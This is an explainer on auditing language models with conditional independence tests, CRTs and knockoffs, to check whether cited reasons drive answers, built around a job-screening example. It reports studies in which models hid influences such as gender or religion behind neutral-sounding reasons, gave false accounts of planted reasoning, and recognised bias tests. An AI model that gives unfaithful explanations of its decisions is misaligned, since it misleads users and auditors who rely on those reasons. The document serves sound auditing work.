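# Using conditional independence tests to check whether a model's cited reasons drive its answers

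## What it means for a cited reason to drive an answer

Large language models usually give reasons along with their answers. A model that rejects a loan application may cite the applicant's debts, a search assistant puts a reference after each statement, and a reasoning model writes out its working before the final answer. People use these reasons to decide how far to trust the answer, but a model can give a sensible reason that had no effect on its answer. An auditor can use statistical tests of conditional independence to check whether a model's answers still depend on what it cited once the rest of the input is fixed.

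A cited reason is a feature, document or reasoning step that a model names or displays as grounds for its answer. The simplest kind is an attribute of the input, such as an applicant's income. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) observed in *Walk the Talk?* that models' explanations tend to refer to broad concepts like this rather than to particular words.

A cited reason can also be a document. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds documents and adds them to the model's input, and the model cites them in its answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, treat such a citation as a kind of explanation if the model writes it with the answer. References that some systems add afterwards, through a separate search, cannot show how the model produced the answer.

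A reasoning step is part of a chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers. The model takes each step as input to everything it writes afterward, so a step can both state a reason for the answer and be a cause of it.

### Faithful and plausible reasons

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws the standard distinction between plausible explanations, which convince people, and faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. A program trained on explanations that people wrote will produce plausible text about any decision, but the text may have nothing to do with the decision. In the paper's worst case, a judge reads such an explanation beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

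Jacovi and Goldberg also concluded that people should not judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help users make better decisions does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlights content words, and would do better at their task, even though the highlights have no connection to the model's reasoning.

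A single cited reason is faithful if it influenced the answer. For cited documents, Wallat and colleagues also require that the document support the statement. A document can support a statement without having influenced it.

An explanation can fail by citing a factor that did not influence the answer or by omitting one that did. Omissions are easy to overlook because they add no false statement to the explanation. But as Matton and colleagues point out, a list of reasons implies that anything missing from it did not matter. In their example, a model kept preferring women for a nursing job without citing gender.

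*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) defines omission in measurable terms. A concept counts as an "unverbalized bias" if adding or removing it shifts a model's yes/no decisions in one direction by more than chance, and the model cites it as justification in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. Dismissing a fact as "not a factor" counts as citing it, but only repeating it from the input does not. In one of the paper's loan applications, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed the answer of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The model called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in one version and acceptable in the other. Because the ratio was the same in both versions, it cannot explain why the answers differed, though it may well have influenced both.

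### A job-screening example

Suppose an employer has a language model screen job applications. Each application comes from a template with five attributes: degree, years of experience, employment gap, gender and postcode. The model answers yes or no on whether to interview the applicant and cites its reasons, for example "Yes: the applicant has a relevant degree and eight years of experience." That reply cites two attributes and implies that the other three played no part.

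The example is invented, but researchers have run similar experiments. Arcuschin and colleagues asked seven models for a yes-or-no decision on 1,336 pairings of a résumé and a job description. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points by race or gender once the prompt included realistic details about the company. The models consistently gave neutral-sounding grounds in their written reasoning.

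In a template, an auditor can change one field and leave the others alone. The parts of a real résumé are harder to separate, so the measured effect of gender depends on what else is held fixed. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with identical work history, education and skills but different signals of gender and ethnicity. Five models' salary estimates averaged 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. But the male and female versions also differed in wording, with adjectives such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers varied the wording separately from the name, honorific and pronouns, those three explicit signals accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect. The adjectives and similar phrases accounted for the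 rest.

A related difficulty is that a test can show that a model uses an applicant's postcode, but not whether the model is using it as a signal of race, income or the length of the commute. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to résumés without names, and the models' decisions became racially biased when the colleges had mostly Black or mostly White students. A postcode could signal race in the same way.

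### Correlation and conditional independence

Suppose the auditor collects the model's answers to 200 applications that differ only in degree and postcode. The model answers yes for 68% of applicants from the north and 32% of applicants from the south. That looks like strong evidence that the model uses the postcode.

| Degree | Postcode | Applications | Yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | North | 80 | 64 | 80% |
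| Yes | South | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| No | North | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| No | South | 80 | 16 | 20% |

Among applicants with a degree the postcode makes no difference, and the same holds among those without one. The north does better only because most of the graduates live there. In the language of probability, the answer and the postcode are conditionally independent given the degree: for someone who already knows the degree, the postcode carries no further information about the answer. In symbols,

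P(answer | postcode, degree) = P(answer | degree).

With more attributes, the right-hand side includes all the others. In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) call a feature "null" if the outcome is independent of it given all the remaining features. They warn that a test for plain correlation will pick out many null features because each is correlated with a feature that matters.

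A correlation check can also miss attributes that drive the answer. For example, a model might say yes only to men with an employment gap and women without one. If there are as many men as women, and half of each group has a gap, men and women get a yes equally often, and so do people with and without gaps. Neither attribute correlates with the answer, yet together they determine it. Candès and colleagues give the same example with two coin flips. A conditional test can find both attributes, because gender determines the answer once the gap is fixed, and vice versa.

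In the screening example, we can infer influence from conditional dependence. The model sees only the form, so if its answer still varies with the postcode while the other four attributes stay fixed, it must be responding to the postcode. It is less safe to infer a lack of influence from conditional independence. If the form gave the applicant's experience in both years and months, neither entry would add information once the other was known, so both would count as null even if the model decided on experience alone.

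### Null hypotheses, p-values and error rates

Real data are noisier than the table. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, stress that the same model can give different answers to the same input on different runs, so a single changed answer is weak evidence of influence. Distinguishing influence from noise requires some statistical vocabulary.

The null hypothesis is the claim under test, here that gender has no influence on the answer given the other four attributes. Suppose the auditor submits every application twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's, and finds 20 pairs in which only one version got a yes. In 15 of them, it was the man's. If the null hypothesis is true, each version was equally likely to get the yes in each of these pairs. The test statistic summarises the evidence as a number, here how far the split is from ten and ten. Its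 null distribution, meaning how likely each value is if the null hypothesis is true, is the same as for how far the number of heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin is from ten. Arcuschin and colleagues used McNemar's test, which is built on this comparison.

The p-value is the probability of a test statistic at least as extreme as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the test are correct. For example, if 20 coin tosses split 15 to 5, the p-value is 0.041, because tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly, in either direction, about 4.1% of the time. Many researchers would call that significant because it is below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

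A p-value of 0.041 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 4.1% chance of being true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this among 25 common misreadings. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found such errors widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. Greenland and colleagues add that a p-value may be small because some assumption other than the null hypothesis is wrong. For example, if the auditor's software also changed an adjective whenever it changed the gender, the adjective could make the test significant.

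Power is the probability that a test detects an influence that exists. If the model's bias makes three quarters of split pairs favour the man in the long run, an auditor with 20 split pairs has about a 62% chance of a significant result. With ten pairs, the chance falls to 24%. A large p-value from a small audit is therefore weak evidence that the influence is absent.

It is much easier to show that a model omitted an influential attribute than to show that it cited one with no influence. To show an omission, an auditor needs a small p-value for an attribute the model did not cite. To show that a cited attribute had no influence, the auditor would need evidence of absence, which a large p-value does not provide. The auditor can report at most that a test with a certain power found no dependence.

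When an audit covers many attributes, false findings can make up a large share of its results. For example, testing five attributes for each of 40 jobs takes 200 tests. If 160 of the attributes have no influence and 40 do, about eight of the 160 will look influential by chance at a cut-off of 0.05. If the power is 60%, the tests will also detect about 24 of the 40 real ones. About a quarter of the attributes declared influential are then wrong, although each test had only a 5% chance of a false alarm. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false findings among the reasons declared influential, with an empty list counting as zero. A method that holds the FDR at 10% does so on average over repeated audits, so the share in any one list may be higher or lower.

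### Why the model's own account cannot settle the matter

Asking the model which attributes it used would take far less effort, but its reply is more output from the same system. McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, describe the answer and the explanation as products of the same causes: the model's parameters, the prompt, any worked examples in it and random sampling. The two may depend on those causes in different ways. Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and argue that models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs.

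Models' explanations seem to carry some information about what drives their answers. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models to make choices according to random weights on five attributes, such as the ceiling height of a flat, without showing them the weights. The weights the models later reported correlated at about 0.5 with the ones that guided their choices, and at about 0.75 after further training in accurate reporting. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had other models predict how 18 language models would answer a slightly altered question. Seeing the original model's explanation removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors.

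So a model's account of itself is evidence. But a correlation of 0.75 still leaves over 40% of the variation unexplained, and an auditor usually wants to know about one particular attribute. In Mayne and colleagues' study, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for instance, declined to swerve a car away from four men and into four women, explaining that it would not take active measures, but it did swerve when the genders were swapped.

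Asking a model directly why it gave an answer can be very unreliable. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted a sentence in three models' reasoning that told them to leave an obvious item off a list, such as Einstein from the greatest scientists of the 20th century. The models usually complied. When asked why the item was missing, they gave the planted reason in 14%, 35% and 71% of cases if it was respectable, and in 1% to 18% if it expressed hatred for humans. Planted text is an artificial test and the criterion for disclosure was strict, but the models mostly gave unrelated reasons that sounded reasonable.

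Reading a model's reasoning as well as its answer can reveal more of what influenced the answer, but not everything. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which reasoning models followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. The answer text did not acknowledge the hint in more than half of these cases, and neither the reasoning nor the answer did in 11.8%.

Reading an answer and its citation also cannot show whether the model relied on the cited document, and better models would not change this. Wallat and colleagues imagine a model that says Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The output is the same whether the model took the fact from the document or already knew it and found a matching citation. To tell these cases apart, an auditor has to see what happens to the answer when the document is different.

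Many faithfulness measures apply that principle by editing inputs or explanations and watching the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these measures rest on different assumptions and can give different results. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested seven of them on cases with a known right answer. They altered one model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both models then deny that Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, and a good measure should score a model's own reason above the other model's. All seven often did no better than chance. An auditor who changes the input and watches the answer therefore also needs to know how often the procedure would raise a false alarm.

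## How conditional randomization tests and knockoffs work

Two statistical methods let an auditor set a limit on false alarms in advance. The conditional randomization test (CRT) gives a p-value for one attribute. Knockoffs give a list of influential attributes with a limited false discovery rate. In both, the auditor makes fake versions of an attribute, which cannot have influenced the answer, then checks whether the real one is more strongly associated with the answer than the fakes are.

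Candès and colleagues proposed the CRT and the general form of knockoffs for problems like finding which of 377,749 genetic variants are linked to Crohn's disease. In such problems, the response is something researchers observe across a population (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022, *SHAP-XRT*). In the job-screening example, the response is the language model's yes or no.

Both methods rest on the model-X assumption that the auditor knows how the attributes are distributed. To test the postcode with a CRT, for instance, the auditor must know how likely an applicant is to live in the north given the other four attributes. The auditor need not assume anything about how the answer depends on the attributes, which helps because nobody can write down how a large language model turns a form into an answer. The methods suit an audit with a template because an auditor who fills in the fields at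 random knows their distribution exactly.

### The conditional randomization test

Suppose the auditor has 400 completed forms with the model's answers and wants to know whether gender influences the answers, conditional on the other four attributes. The test has four steps.

1. Choose a test statistic that measures how much gender seems to matter, and compute it from the real data. Candès and colleagues use the size of a coefficient in a lasso, a kind of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero. Here the lasso would predict the model's answers from all five attributes.
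2. Make a fake gender column. For each form, draw a gender at random from its distribution given the other four attributes, without looking at the answer. If 70% of applicants with the same degree, experience, gap and postcode are women, the form gets "woman" with probability 0.7.
3. Replace the real column with the fake one, leave everything else alone, and compute the statistic again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K fake columns, and report

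p = (1 + number of fake columns with a statistic at least as large as the real one) / (K + 1).

The auditor does not run the language model again. Its original answers stay attached to the forms, and only the auditor's regression changes.

Suppose the coefficient on the real gender column is 0.83. The auditor makes 199 fake columns, and three of them give a coefficient of 0.83 or more. The p-value is (1 + 3) / (199 + 1) = 0.02, so at the usual cut-off of 0.05 the auditor would conclude that gender influences the answers.

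Statistics packages can compute a p-value for a regression coefficient from a formula, but the formula can fail badly when there are many features. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regressions with 500 observations and 200 features. A feature with no influence should get a p-value below 0.05 in 5% of simulations, but it did in 17% to 19%.

The auditor must draw the fake values given the other attributes, because shuffling the column gives the wrong answer. In the earlier table of 200 applications, the north led the south by 36 points only because most graduates lived in the north. Shuffling the postcodes breaks their link with degrees, so the gap in the shuffled data is usually within 14 points of zero. The real gap of 36 points then looks like overwhelming evidence that the model uses postcode. A CRT instead gives graduates a northern postcode with probability 0.8 and others with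 probability 0.2. The fake postcodes then also produce a gap of about 36 points, and the p-value is around 0.5.

In *The Holdout Randomization Test*, Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (2018) measured how much shuffling columns raises the false discovery rate. They simulated data with 500 correlated features, 40 of which mattered, and aimed for a rate of 10%. When they shuffled columns, the actual rate was nearly 80%.

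### Why the p-value is valid

A valid p-value falls below any cut-off α with probability at most α when the null hypothesis is true. In the proof that the CRT's p-value is valid, X is the real gender column, Z is the other four columns and Y is the answers.

The auditor drew every fake column from the distribution of X given Z, without using Y. If the null hypothesis is true, the real column behaves in the same way, because conditional independence means that

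P(X | Z, Y) = P(X | Z).

So once Z and Y are fixed, the real column and the 199 fakes are 200 independent draws from the same distribution. This makes them exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Someone who saw the 200 columns in random order, along with Z and Y, could not tell which one was real.

The auditor computes the statistic in the same way from every column, so the 200 statistics are also exchangeable. If there are no ties, the real one is equally likely to have any rank. The p-value is 0.02 or less only if the real statistic is among the four largest, which has probability 4/200, or 0.02. In general, the p-value is at most α only if the real statistic is among the largest α(K + 1), rounded down, which has probability at most α. Ties can only raise the p-value, because a fake statistic equal to the real one is counted as if it were larger.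 The bound of α holds for any values of Z and Y, so it also holds when averaged over them.

The 1s in the formula count the real column, which is one of the 200. Without them, an auditor would report a p-value of zero whenever no fake matched the real statistic. But that happens once in 200 tests even if gender has no influence, so the p-value should be 0.005.

Zhong, Kuffner and Lahiri (2021) give the argument from ranks in *Conditional Randomization Rank Test*. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) shows that the null hypothesis holds exactly when the real feature and a redrawn copy are exchangeable. Tests that run while data are still arriving also rely on this equivalence. The proof assumes that the auditor draws from the right distribution, but *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (2018) proves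 that slight errors in that distribution raise the false-alarm rate only slightly.

The proof holds for any statistic the auditor chooses. Even an uninformative one, such as the number of women whose form has an even serial number, would give a valid p-value, but it would have almost no chance of detecting a bias. *Conditional Independence Testing Using Exchangeable Pairs* (2025) stresses that the CRT's performance depends critically on the statistic. A large p-value may therefore mean only that the auditor's statistic was insensitive to the way gender matters.

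### Avoiding a new fit for every copy

The best test statistics usually come from complex predictive models, which are slow to fit, and the CRT requires K + 1 fits for each attribute. Testing many attributes also requires a larger K, because the p-values must be smaller to remain significant after correction for multiple tests. Candès and colleagues compared the CRT with knockoffs in repeated simulations with 600 features. Even with shortcuts, the comparison took about three years of computing time, of which the knockoffs took about six hours.

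Tansey and colleagues' holdout randomization test requires training only one predictor. The auditor splits the forms, for example 80% and 20%, and trains the predictor on the larger part to predict the language model's answers. The test statistic is the predictor's error on the smaller, held-out part. For each fake gender column, the auditor replaces the real values in the held-out forms with the fake ones and measures the same predictor's error again. If gender helps to predict the answers, the fake values should increase the error. The p-value is based on how many fake columns give an error no higher than the real column's.

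This is a special case of the CRT, and the same proof applies because the auditor fixed the predictor before using the held-out forms. A flexible predictor picks up chance patterns in its training data, including accidental links between gender and the answers. If the auditor tested the predictor on the forms used to train it, replacing the real gender values with fake ones would break those links and make its predictions worse, so gender could look influential when it was not.

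Testing only on held-out forms lowers power, because fewer forms count towards the test. Tansey and colleagues also tried a cross-validated version. The auditor divides the data into, say, five parts, trains five predictors that each leave out a different part, and tests each predictor on the part it left out. This raised power considerably. They could not prove that the resulting p-values are valid, but in simulations the p-values were valid or conservative.

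Better predictors generally gave the test more power, but random forests were an exception. A random forest combines many decision trees that split the data at particular values, so replacing a value with a slightly different one often leaves the prediction unchanged.

Tansey and colleagues also applied the cross-validated test to a study of how cancer cells respond to a drug. The original researchers had ranked genetic features by the size of their coefficients in a predictive model. At a target false discovery rate of 20%, the test selected only five of the top ten features, and the fourth-ranked feature had a p-value of 0.997. The test also selected 33 lower-ranked features, including one ranked 672nd. So an importance score can be a poor guide to whether a feature carries information that the other features don't.

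*Fast and Powerful Conditional Randomization Testing via Distillation*, by Liu, Katsevich and colleagues (2020), avoids the repeated fits without setting any data aside. The answers and the other four attributes are the same for every fake column, so the auditor can do the expensive work on them once. In the screening example, the distilled CRT could go like this:

1. Fit a model that predicts the answers from degree, experience, gap and postcode, leaving out gender.
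2. For each form, subtract the predicted probability of a yes from the actual answer, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. This leaves the part of the answer that the other attributes do not explain.
3. Code women as 1 and men as 0, and subtract the probability that the applicant is a woman given the other attributes.
4. Multiply the results of steps 2 and 3 for each form, add up the products, and ignore the sign of the total. This is the test statistic.

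If women get fewer yeses than their other attributes predict, most of the products are negative and the total is far from zero. The auditor repeats only steps 3 and 4 for each fake gender column, and these steps take almost no time.

The auditor does not need fake columns if the tested attribute follows a normal distribution given the others. Under the null hypothesis, the total before dropping the sign is then also normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation the auditor can calculate, so a formula gives the p-value. Liu and colleagues can transform attributes that are not normal to fit this formula. Ordinary fake columns are the better choice for attributes with two values, like gender here, because transforming them reduced power by up to 40 percentage points.

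In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the distilled CRT took about one five-hundredth of the original CRT's computing time. Each had more power than the other in some settings. The distilled CRT consistently had more power than the holdout test, by up to about 50 percentage points.

Its simplest form is weak at finding attributes that matter only in combination. For the model that says yes only to men with an employment gap and women without one, step 1 finds nothing and the products in step 4 cancel out, because neither attribute predicts the answer by itself. Liu and colleagues' second version keeps a few of the other attributes and looks for combinations of gender with each of them. This raised power by up to 25 points when such combinations mattered. By default, however, it keeps the attributes that best predict the answer by themselves, so it could still leave out the employment gap. With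 only four other attributes, the auditor can keep them all.

Zhong and colleagues also reduce the fitting, by putting the real column and all the fakes into one regression and comparing their coefficients. As long as the procedure treats all these columns alike, the coefficients are exchangeable under the null hypothesis and the proof still holds.

### How knockoffs work

With knockoffs, the auditor makes one fake copy of every attribute and tests all the attributes together. Barber and Candès (2014) introduced the method in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* for linear regressions with more observations than attributes. A later version by Candès and colleagues works for any number of attributes and any relationship between them and the response, if the auditor knows the attributes' joint distribution.

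Knockoffs must have two properties. First, swapping any set of attributes with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. For example, the five attributes and their knockoffs make ten columns, which must have the same joint distribution after swapping gender with fake gender and postcode with fake postcode. Second, the knockoffs must carry no information about the answer beyond what the real attributes carry. The auditor can guarantee this by making the knockoffs without looking at the answers.

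The swap property is stricter than what the CRT requires. Suppose two normally distributed attributes have a correlation of 0.5, and the auditor redraws each one separately given the other, as in a CRT. The two fakes then have a correlation of only 0.125, which distinguishes them from the originals. Candès and colleagues' general solution is to draw the knockoffs in sequence. The auditor draws the first given all the other attributes, the second given all the other attributes and the first knockoff, and so on. This can be hard because each step requires a new conditional distribution. If the attributes are independent of each other, as when an auditor fills in each field of a template separately at random, the auditor can simply draw a second set of random values the same way.

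For normally distributed attributes there is an exact recipe. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the attributes X, after shifting each one to have a mean of zero. The knockoffs X̃ must satisfy

Cov(X̃, X̃) = Σ and Cov(X, X̃) = Σ − diag(s),

where diag(s) is a matrix with the numbers s₁, s₂, … on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The covariances between different attributes are therefore the same whether the auditor looks at originals, knockoffs or a mixture. Only the covariance between an attribute and its own knockoff is lower, by sⱼ. Given X, the auditor draws X̃ from a normal distribution with

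mean X − XΣ⁻¹diag(s) and covariance 2diag(s) − diag(s)Σ⁻¹diag(s).

For two attributes with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the auditor can set both values of s to 1. The recipe then becomes

X̃₁ = −⅓X₁ + ⅔X₂ + e and X̃₂ = ⅔X₁ − ⅓X₂ + e,

where e is random noise with variance ⅔, shared by both knockoffs. Each knockoff has no correlation with its own original, and a correlation of 0.5 with the other original and the other knockoff.

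A larger s makes each knockoff less like its original, and so a better control. But if the values of s are too large, no set of variables can have the required covariances. If the two attributes have a correlation of 0.9, the largest value of s they can share is 0.2. Each knockoff then has a correlation of 0.8 with its original, which makes it hard to tell whether the original or the knockoff drives the answer.

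### From knockoffs to a list of attributes

The auditor now fits one model that predicts the answers from all the attributes and all the knockoffs. For each attribute, the statistic W is the attribute's importance minus its knockoff's importance. In a lasso, for example, importance can be the size of the coefficient. A large positive W suggests that the attribute influences the answer.

The statistic must have a "flip-sign" property, meaning that swapping an attribute with its knockoff changes the sign of that attribute's W and leaves the others the same. If the attribute has no influence, the swap doesn't change the joint distribution of the columns and the answers, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. Candès and colleagues prove that, whatever the sizes of the statistics, the signs for all such attributes behave like independent tosses of a fair coin.

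Suppose the auditor selects every attribute with a W of at least t. An attribute without influence is as likely to have a W of −t or below as one of t or above, so the number of attributes at or below −t is a reasonable estimate of the number of false findings among those selected. If anything, the estimate is too high on average, because an influential attribute may occasionally have a W of −t or below too.

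Barber and Candès's "knockoff+" rule uses this estimate to set the threshold. For a target false discovery rate q, the auditor picks the smallest t among the sizes of the observed statistics for which

(1 + number of W ≤ −t) / (number of W ≥ t) ≤ q,

and selects every attribute with a W of at least t. If no t qualifies, the auditor selects nothing.

Suppose the form has twelve attributes instead of five, with these statistics:

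5.1, 4.4, 3.9, 3.0, 2.6, 2.2, 1.9, −1.5, 1.2, 0.8, −0.6, −0.4.

The auditor tries each possible threshold, starting with the smallest:

| t | Number of W ≥ t | Number of W ≤ −t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9 | 3 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 2 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| 1.2 | 8 | 1 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 1 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| 1.9 | 7 | 0 | 1/7 = 0.14 |

With q = 0.2, the threshold is 1.9 and the auditor selects seven attributes. With q = 0.1, the auditor selects none. Higher thresholds do not help, because they leave fewer attributes in the denominator while the numerator stays at 1. With q = 0.1, the rule can only select ten or more attributes, or none.

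The 1 is added to the number of negative statistics because the false discovery rate could otherwise exceed its target. If no attribute has any influence, the W furthest from zero is positive half the time. When it is positive, the estimated share of false findings at that threshold would be zero without the 1. The auditor would therefore select at least one attribute in at least half of such audits. Every selection would be false, so the false discovery rate would be at least 50%, whatever the target.

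An auditor who already has a trained predictor cannot avoid the new fit by replacing one attribute at a time with its knockoff and using the rise in the predictor's error as W. *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) explains why. The predictor uses the real postcode when the auditor computes W for gender. Swapping the postcode with its knockoff would therefore change W for gender too, which violates the flip-sign property, so the signs are no longer independent coin tosses. Tansey and colleagues tried a similar shortcut in simulations. It had about as much power as their holdout test, but for some predictors the false discovery rate exceeded the target.

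Reyero Lobo and colleagues' alternative compares two fakes for each attribute. The auditor draws the first conditional on the other attributes, and the second conditional on both the other attributes and the answer. If the attribute has no influence, the answer adds no information about it, so both fakes come from the same distribution and the predictor should do equally well with either. If the attribute does have influence, the predictor should do better with the second fake. This method works with any trained predictor and needs no held-out data, but the auditor has to estimate how the attribute depends on the answer.

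### One p-value for each attribute or one list

A CRT can test a single cited reason. If the model rejected applicants and repeatedly cited their lack of experience, the auditor can test experience alone and report a p-value. Knockoffs cannot do this, because an attribute without influence has an even chance of a positive W. Their evidence comes from the signs of all the W values together, and their guarantee covers only the full list of selected attributes. Knockoffs are more useful for finding influential attributes that the model failed to cite, especially when there are hundreds of candidates.

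An auditor can also turn CRT p-values into a list, usually with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets a stricter cut-off when fewer p-values are small. The procedure is not guaranteed to control the false discovery rate for every kind of dependence between the p-values, though Liu and colleagues found that it worked well in simulations. Knockoffs do guarantee that control, but CRT p-values also work with other standards, such as a limit on the chance of even one false finding.

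Candès and colleagues found the original CRT somewhat more powerful than knockoffs in their simulations with 600 features. Liu and colleagues found that neither knockoffs nor the distilled CRT was better overall. Knockoffs did better when the influential features were spread evenly among the others, while the distilled CRT did better when they were next to each other. When very few features mattered, only the distilled CRT had any power.

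Liu and colleagues also ran the methods on data from 1,396 breast cancer cases to look for genes related to the stage of the disease. They tested 164 genes with a target false discovery rate of 10% and repeated each analysis 300 times with different random draws.

| Method | Complex fits needed | Result | Average time per run | Genes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CRT | K + 1 per gene | p-values | 443 minutes | 3 in most runs |
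| Holdout test | One | p-values | 3.1 minutes | 3 in most runs |
| Distilled CRT | At most one per gene | p-values | 0.8 minutes | 5 in most runs |
| Knockoffs | One, with twice as many features | A list | 0.3 minutes | None in about 45% of runs, at least 10 in the rest |

The knockoff results varied because each run used a single random set of knockoffs, and the number of genes to find was close to the minimum that the rule can select. Someone who ran knockoffs only once on these data could have reported no genes or at least ten. A CRT averages over many fake columns, and increasing K makes its p-value more stable.

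## Which hypothesis to test when the response is the model's own output

In an audit of a language model, the model computes the response from the attributes being tested, unlike in a study of genes and disease. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) argued in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* that conditional independence is the wrong null hypothesis in this case.

### The determinism objection

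Suppose the screening model gives each application a score f(x, z), such as the model's probability of answering yes, where x is the postcode and z is the other four attributes. Once z is fixed, the score can vary only with x, so it is conditionally independent of the postcode only if f(x, z) is exactly the same for every postcode that an applicant with attributes z could have. In a neural network, every input feeds into the output, so changing "north" to "south" will almost always move the score a little, perhaps from 0.8312 to 0.8311. Even that small a change makes the null hypothesis false. Burns and colleagues conclude that it is false for every attribute, so an auditor learns nothing from rejecting it.

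The objection is right about scores, although the hypothesis still has a clear meaning. For a deterministic model, it means that the postcode makes no difference at all. But a difference of 0.0001 refutes it just as a difference of 0.5 does, and an auditor who can read the scores needs only two runs of the model to find either.

Answers in words are coarser than scores. At a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most probable next word, it answers yes whether the probability of a yes is 0.95 or 0.85. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Compared to What?* to show that counting changed answers can miss a real shift. If the probability stays above one half for every postcode, the answer never changes and the null hypothesis holds exactly, even though the score depends on the postcode.

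In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five current models four copies of one application under names that signalled different races, and asked for a ranking with ties allowed. The models tied the copies every time, and did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. But they never tied the applications when these also differed in quality, so a result from the first kind of ranking need not carry over to the second. When asked an open question about the request's purpose, the models recognised the identical copies as a test of bias in 89% of cases. Vohra and Ravikiran add that a model can give different answers to the same input even at a temperature of zero.

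At higher temperatures the model samples its answer, so a shift in the probability of a yes changes the distribution of answers and makes the null hypothesis false again. In practice this matters less than it does for scores, because small shifts are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 50.1%, an auditor would need about four million applications from each region. With 200 from each, the auditor would have the same chance of detecting a gap of about 14 percentage points. An audit of that size would flag the 0.1-point shift hardly more often than it would raise a false alarm.

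Language models pose a similar problem in another form, since almost any edit to a prompt changes some answers. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they reworded one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. They propose replacing the null hypothesis of no change with one of no more change than a harmless edit would cause:

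E[d(p, p′) − d(p, p″)] ≤ 0.

Here p is the original prompt, p′ has the gender swapped, p″ is a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the words, and d measures how far apart the model's output distributions are. When Yang and colleagues applied comparisons like this to an earlier medical study, only 5 of 120 tests were significant.

Comparing only how often answers change can still miss a bias. If paraphrases and gender swaps each change 15% of a model's answers, but the paraphrases turn yes into no as often as no into yes while the gender swaps nearly always favour men, the model is biased. Yang and colleagues therefore also test the direction of the change, and found a clear gender bias in how a model guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

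### Redrawing one value in one input

The CRT is a population test, meaning a test of whether a feature matters across many inputs. Burns and colleagues propose a local test, which concerns a feature's observed value in one particular input. Their Interpretability Randomization Test (IRT) requires a distribution Q of replacement values for the attribute given the others, and a test statistic T, which can simply be the model's score. The null hypothesis is

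T(f(X)) and T(f(X̃)) have the same distribution,

where X̃ is the application X with the tested attribute redrawn from Q. Burns and colleagues state a broader version as well, that the real statistic tends to be no larger than the redrawn ones. A test of equality also covers that version, because equality is the case in which large values of the real statistic are most likely.

For one applicant, the IRT goes as follows.

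1. Run the model on the real application and compute the statistic t.
2. Redraw the tested attribute from Q, leave the rest of the application alone, and run the model on the result. Repeat this K times to get K statistics.
3. Report p = (1 + number of redrawn statistics at least as large as t) / (K + 1).
4. Do the same for the other attributes and correct for multiple tests, for example with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

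The formula is the CRT's, but the IRT requires a new output from the model for every redraw.

The p-value depends only on how the real score ranks among the redrawn ones, not on how much they differ. If the real score is 0.8312 and all 199 redrawn scores are 0.8311, the p-value is 0.005. The IRT avoids the problem of rejecting the null hypothesis for every attribute, but an auditor still has to look at the scores to judge whether the influence was large.

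The test's results depend heavily on Q. If Q is the attribute's true distribution given the others, as in a CRT, then a randomly chosen application and its redrawn version have the same joint distribution. So f(X) and f(X̃) have the same distribution for any model, even one that decides on this attribute alone. By the exchangeability argument behind the CRT, at most 5% of applications would get a p-value of 0.05 or less. The test would pick out applicants with unusual values of the attribute, however much the model relied on it for everyone else.

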